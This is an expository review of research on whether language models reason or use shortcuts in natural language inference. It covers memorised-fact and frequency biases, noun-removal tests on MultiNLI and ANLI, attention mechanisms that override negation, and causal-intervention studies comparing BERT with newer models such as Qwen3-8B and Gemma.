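Large generative models also take shortcuts on inference tasks, and some of those shortcuts come from pretraining rather than NLI data. Some of these models also have internal states that act like separate records of whether two sentences describe the same event and whether their negations agree. Researchers have found comparable structure in BERT only after extra training on logical examples. BERT's results, good or bad, don't transfer directly, so researchers have had to repeat the tests on larger models.

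The newer models also do the task differently. Llama, Qwen and GPT learn to predict the next token, and each token can take in information only from the tokens before it. Unlike in BERT, the premise's hidden states can't depend on the hypothesis when the premise comes first in the prompt. The label is the next token after a cue such as "Answer:". Researchers can therefore test these models without any NLI fine-tuning, but they rarely know how much NLI data the pretraining text contained. With BERT, they at least know which labelled examples the model was trained on.

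### Memorised facts and word frequency

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on sentence pairs that share two names but differ in the words connecting them. Most of their tests use inferences that hold in only one direction, such as from "defeat" to "play". Each prompt included four worked examples, because without them the models did little better than chance.

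The models turned out to favour hypotheses they already believed. McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then gave it a premise with a randomly chosen predicate, such as "George Bush resided in Texas" for the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". When a model had judged the hypothesis true, it was 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly. (A manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were real entailments after all, so not every such answer was an error.)

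Changing the names also affected GPT-3.5's answers, although names are irrelevant to whether one predicate entails another. The model recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names of the same type and 55.3% with common ones. Part of this fall reflects a higher threshold for answering "entailment", since the share of those answers that were right rose from 62.4% to 68.8%.

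The models also tended to predict entailment when the premise's predicate was rarer than the hypothesis's. This prediction is often right, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. The table compares pairs where each bias gives the right label with pairs where it gives the wrong one. Scores run from 0 for a random classifier to 100 for a perfect one.

| Model | Memory gives right label | Memory gives wrong label | Frequency gives right label | Frequency gives wrong label |
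|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Memory had a smaller effect on RTE-1, an older and more varied NLI test, where PaLM scored 87.1 when memory gave the right label and 83.4 when it did not. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' success remains unexplained after controlling for both biases and could come from a general ability to infer.

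The frequency bias is directly relevant to BERT. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that hypernyms among WordNet's verbs are on average about three times as frequent as their hyponyms, so a model could use frequency as a rough guide to which of two words is more general. One alternative explanation of BERT's 94.4% on the plain MoNLI pairs was that it compared how general the two nouns were without checking that they were related. Frequency would make that comparison easier, though it is probably too noisy to produce such a high score by itself. BERT would also learn the cue only weakly from MultiNLI, where the hypothesis's predicates are on average 5% more frequent than the premise's in entailed pairs and 5% less frequent in the other pairs.

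Fine-tuning can strengthen this bias while appearing to improve inference. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned newer models on a set of counterfactual but valid inferences. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on test pairs that fit the frequency pattern, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on pairs that go against it. Mistral-7B's score rose from 65.3 to 83.6 on the first group and from 57.2 to 58.8 on the second. Cheng and colleagues sorted existing pairs by frequency rather than changing the frequency itself, so the second group may be harder for other reasons, but that would not explain why training helped the first group so much more.

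The later paper *MemoReason* (2026) gives evidence that the memory bias isn't just models recalling answers. It put fictitious entities into documents and asked models questions about them. Scores fell, but on reasoning questions the models gave the remembered real-world answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time. Familiar names seem to help models use a text, even when the models don't replace what it says with a memorised fact.

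### Test pairs with the nouns removed

MultiNLI's own cues still affect scores in 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from test pairs and measured how much of a model's above-chance performance survived:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact pairs − chance)

For comparison they used ANLI, whose writers tried to produce hypotheses that strong models would get wrong, which leaves fewer easy cues.

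| System | *R* on MultiNLI | *R* on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

Like fine-tuned RoBERTa, the prompted models lose much less on MultiNLI than on ANLI, although the two RoBERTa figures come from different models and RoBERTa's ANLI training included MultiNLI. Grok 4.7, the only prompted model that reasons before it answers, shows almost no difference between the two tasks, but it is a single model tested on 400 items per task.

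The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which has been online for years. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. With the nouns removed, all eight models tested kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the items without the cues. Memorisation can't explain these differences, since the items were new.

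The result does not show that the models ignore nouns when nouns are present. Srikanth and Rudinger's objection to hypothesis-only tests applies here too, since a system that can guess from half the input may still use all of it when it can. On intact items without the usual cues, the eight models scored 93–98%. The hypotheses in this group were longer, and most items had only one human annotator, but a model that had only MultiNLI's shortcuts would be unlikely to score this high. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes understanding. That is right for MultiNLI, where using cues and making inferences can lead to similar scores.

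### Negation and the attention that overrides it

BERT's errors on negated pairs could mean that a model has no record of "not", or that it has one that fails to affect its answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second possibility in generative models. They wrote 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each with a right answer ("mammal") and an answer that would be right without the negation ("frog"). They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answers.

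| Model | Right without "not" | Right with "not" | "Not" shifts the odds the right way | Right with "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |

Adding "not" almost always moves the odds towards the right answer, but often not far enough for the model to choose it. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network by letting each token attend only to itself and to the first token. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 17 points in Llama and 21 in Mistral. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network, which suggests that late attention heads promote words associated with "amphibian" after earlier ones have processed the "not".

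These gains are somewhat too high because the best starting layer was chosen using the same prompts on which the gains were measured. Even with them, the models get about a third of the negated prompts wrong, where random guessing would get half wrong. The override explains some of the failures, and a weak response to negation must explain the rest. Removing heads from BERT's heuristic core mostly made it worse at the harder sentences, whereas these late heads seem to do more harm than good on negated prompts and add little on ordinary ones.

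Zhou and colleagues also asked whether the models build a representation of "not Y" or merely suppress Y. They translated the output of attention in layers 10–18 of Llama into the words it promotes or suppresses most. For more than 80% of prompts, at least one promoted word related to "not Y", such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%, at least one suppressed word related to Y. They conclude that construction matters more than suppression. The criterion is lenient, because one match among the top ten words in any of the nine layers is enough. It also favours construction, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

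A second study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), describes the mechanism differently. It tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the question without "not", it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Such questions are strange, and a reader might take the "not" for a slip, so the rates probably overstate how often models misread negation in ordinary text. But the models were also more likely to repeat the original answer when they were more confident of it, which should not happen if they were identifying that answer as the one to exclude.

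Yoon and colleagues found three changes inside Gemma 3 12B under negation. Attention heads that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", become weaker, other heads strengthen the information that the answer is a city, and certain neurons promote a default alternative, such as "Paris". This default tends to be the same whatever the original answer was. When it is the answer that the model should exclude, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

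Both studies find that the models respond to "not" by promoting an alternative, which looks more like a heuristic that usually gives an acceptable answer than a rule for negation. The studies disagree about whether the alternative depends on what the sentence negates. This may be because they used different tasks, since "not a gas" has a natural opposite, unlike "not the capital of Spain".

Training reduces this failure, as it did in BERT. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma on negated questions from one dataset, with larger corrections where the model had been more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on that dataset and from 47% to 85% on five others.

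Model size may matter too. Tariq, Cong and colleagues, in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, report that GPT-2 Small scored near chance on artificial logic problems and relied on which words were present. In Gemma-2-27B, tested with made-up words, they found a small set of features that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing those features could reverse the model's logical state. But the two models differ in much more than size. Evidence for a negation mechanism in GPT-2 Small is also weak. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, found influential attention heads in layers 4–6, but removing them made the model less sensitive to negation on the paper's own sentences and slightly more sensitive on an outside test.

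### Matching events and comparing their negations

The closest successor to the MoNLI experiments is the work of Doan and colleagues on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Like the 2023 BERT study, it looks for rotated coordinates that act like the variables of a procedure. Unlike that study, it leaves the models as their developers released them, with no fine-tuning on logical examples. The prompts give one or three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and ask whether the claim is true, false or unknown. The proposed procedure is:

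1. Set *m* to 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Give each sentence a polarity *p* of +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated, and multiply the two to get *ρ*.
3. Answer "true" if *mρ* is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0.

For each variable, Doan and colleagues searched for 64 coordinates whose values would have the predicted effect when copied from one input to another. They used several controls to distinguish each variable from the others. The table gives the lowest score across these controls, measured at the last token of the claim.

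| Variable | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0% | 88.1% |
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Whether the polarities agree (*ρ*) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Whether the events match (*m*) | 88.4% | 90.7% |

Starting from a pair about different events, they also copied two variables together, *m* from one input and *ρ* from another. The models gave the predicted "true" or "false" 63–98% of the time, compared with at most 12.5% when only one variable was copied.

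Makelov and colleagues had warned that a swap can work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Doan and colleagues ran a check for this that the BERT study did not report. They replaced the values of the *ρ* coordinates with values from random examples, and accuracy fell by 50–64 points more than when they did the same to random coordinates, so the models evidently depend on this part of the state.

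Doan and colleagues found the coordinates using only sentences with "did not", but swaps from those sentences into sentences with other forms, including "failed to", gave the predicted label at least 98% of the time. On 620 MultiNLI pairs chosen to fit the procedure, swaps that should reverse the answer between true and false did so 85–91% of the time.

Even so, *ρ* does not mean the same thing everywhere. When its coordinates came from a pair about different events but with the same value of *ρ*, the answer should have stayed the same, yet it changed at least 86% of the time. When the events match, *ρ* determines the answer, so the coordinates might simply hold "true" or "false". It was also hard to tell a stored relation from a stored answer in the first MoNLI experiments.

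The procedure also omits the step on which BERT failed. It treats "plants" and "flowers" as different objects, so it returns "unknown" for the example of the children, even though not holding plants means not holding flowers. The study is good evidence that two models without special training can separate the content of a sentence from its polarity, but it offers no evidence that they reverse the relation between two words under "not". The two models are also not typical, since four of the seven that Doan and colleagues first considered scored below 60% when the events did not match.

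### The operation or only the label

A contradiction can come from "not", an antonym or a quantifier such as "no". *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) tests whether models represent which of these produced the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 1,800 examples, each with a premise and two hypotheses. The second hypothesis changes the first by one of six operations: negation, an antonym, a quantifier, a more general word, a more specific word, or a different word of the same kind ("designers" for "engineers").

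They ran four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on both versions and subtracted one hidden state from the other. For each operation, they kept the four directions in which these differences varied most. A classifier given only those directions identified the operation with 85–99% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. However, the directions for different operations overlap. Differences produced by negation were barely more concentrated in the negation directions than differences produced by the other operations.

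A classifier could reach high accuracy here by recognising added words rather than the operations, because negated hypotheses contain "not" and many with a changed quantifier contain "no". Aljaafari and colleagues also note that each operation goes with one label. Three produce contradictions and three are supposed to produce neutral pairs. They ran additional controls for this but leave the full solution, pairing every operation with every label, to future work. MoNLI is better designed in this respect because its negated pairs include both of its labels.

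At least one of the labels is also doubtful. In the example that substitutes a more general word, the premise says that a company hired three new engineers, and the hypothesis changes from "hired new engineers" to "hired new staff". The study labels this neutral, but engineers are staff, so the premise entails the new hypothesis. Natural logic starts from this kind of inference, from a hyponym to its hypernym.

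To test whether the directions affect the models' answers, Aljaafari and colleagues added them to the hidden states of unchanged examples. This shifted the answer towards the expected label in three of the four models, but had almost no effect in Gemma 3 4B, whose directions were the most distinct. In the other three, adding a direction could have changed the answer to "contradiction", for example, by acting on the label itself. However, a direction taken from one operation seldom worked on examples of another, which is some evidence against that explanation. The study supports the claim that hidden states contain more than the label, but it doesn't show whether the models use the operation to reach the label.

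### What a mechanism can establish

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that systematic thought is a matter of representations, not behaviour. Anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat", and they held that only a system with structured representations guarantees this. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) infer that good scores on new combinations of words can't show whether a language model has such representations. On this view, challenge sets can't settle the dispute about BERT, but experiments on hidden states at least examine the model's representations.

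Yanaka and Yamamoto's own results show how hard it is to separate the two. They gave Qwen3-4B ten examples of marking which words a "not" applies to. On new sentences, it was right 76% of the time when it had to copy out the words, 33% when it had to give only the last one, and 0% when it had to write a string of zeros and ones. Since it could usually copy out the right words, the 0% score can't mean that it is unable to identify them. They then tried to extract a single vector that would make the model do each task without examples. This worked well for finding the negation word, but much less well for the words it applies to.

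Others doubt that language models usually have a general procedure to find. Nikankin and colleagues say that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that together give the right answer. If the same is true of inference, asking whether a model reasons or uses shortcuts is the wrong question, because enough narrow rules can cover most of what a general one would. The two still differ on unusual inputs. A bag of rules should fail in some cases and not others, as Gemma does when the city to exclude is the one it tends to answer with, while a general procedure should work equally well for all cities.

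Interventions can help decide between them, but a match alone proves little, because a flexible enough alignment map can produce one. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore judge a mechanism by whether it predicts what the model will do on new inputs. By that standard, Doan and colleagues have explained something about Qwen3-8B, because coordinates found with "did not" predicted the effect of swaps with "failed to". They say their method does not identify a unique variable, and their evidence covers only one kind of sentence.

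The claim that a model "reasons" is much broader than anything these experiments tested. Zhou and colleagues found both a useful response to negation and a shortcut that works against it in the same network, on the same prompts. Neither result shows whether the model can reason about negation in general.

### From BERT to the systems of late 2026

BERT-base has 110 million parameters. Among the models in these mechanistic studies, GPT-2 Small is about the same size, and the others have between 1.7 and 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't use these methods on the strongest systems because they can't inspect the hidden states. The evidence from interventions therefore comes from models much less capable than the best ones, and BERT is less capable still.

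Written intermediate steps may matter more than model size. BERT must turn a sentence pair into a label within 12 layers. A generative model that writes out its reasoning can write down a partial result and read it back, so it can carry out many more steps than it has layers. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies models that solve puzzles by writing down which known fact they use, which rule they apply and what follows. The models' predictions were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule.

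For each of these decisions, about 3% of the attention heads were enough to restore most of the model's normal behaviour after the researchers altered the facts or rules in the prompt. Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy on two standard tests of deduction, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. Scores on a general-knowledge test also fell somewhat, so the heads are not used only for logic. The damaged models still wrote steps in the correct format, but the steps were no longer logical, so a well-formed chain of reasoning does not prove that the model derived each step from the last.

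By late 2026, language models had produced machine-checked proofs of open mathematical problems, so BERT's failures cannot show a limit on language models in general. BERT's trouble with passives and with "not" reflects its size, its pretraining and the examples in MultiNLI. There is no reason to expect the same trouble, based on BERT's results, in a model that differs in all three.

A checked proof is also much stronger evidence of ability than a correct NLI label. A model that guesses "contradiction" from a negation word will often be right, but no such cue can produce a long argument in which every step is valid. Checking the proof doesn't show how the model found it, though. The model might have used a general procedure, or it might have tried many moves that looked promising and discarded those that failed. Mathematicians also use trial and error, so even a complete account of the model's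 search might not settle whether to call it reasoning.
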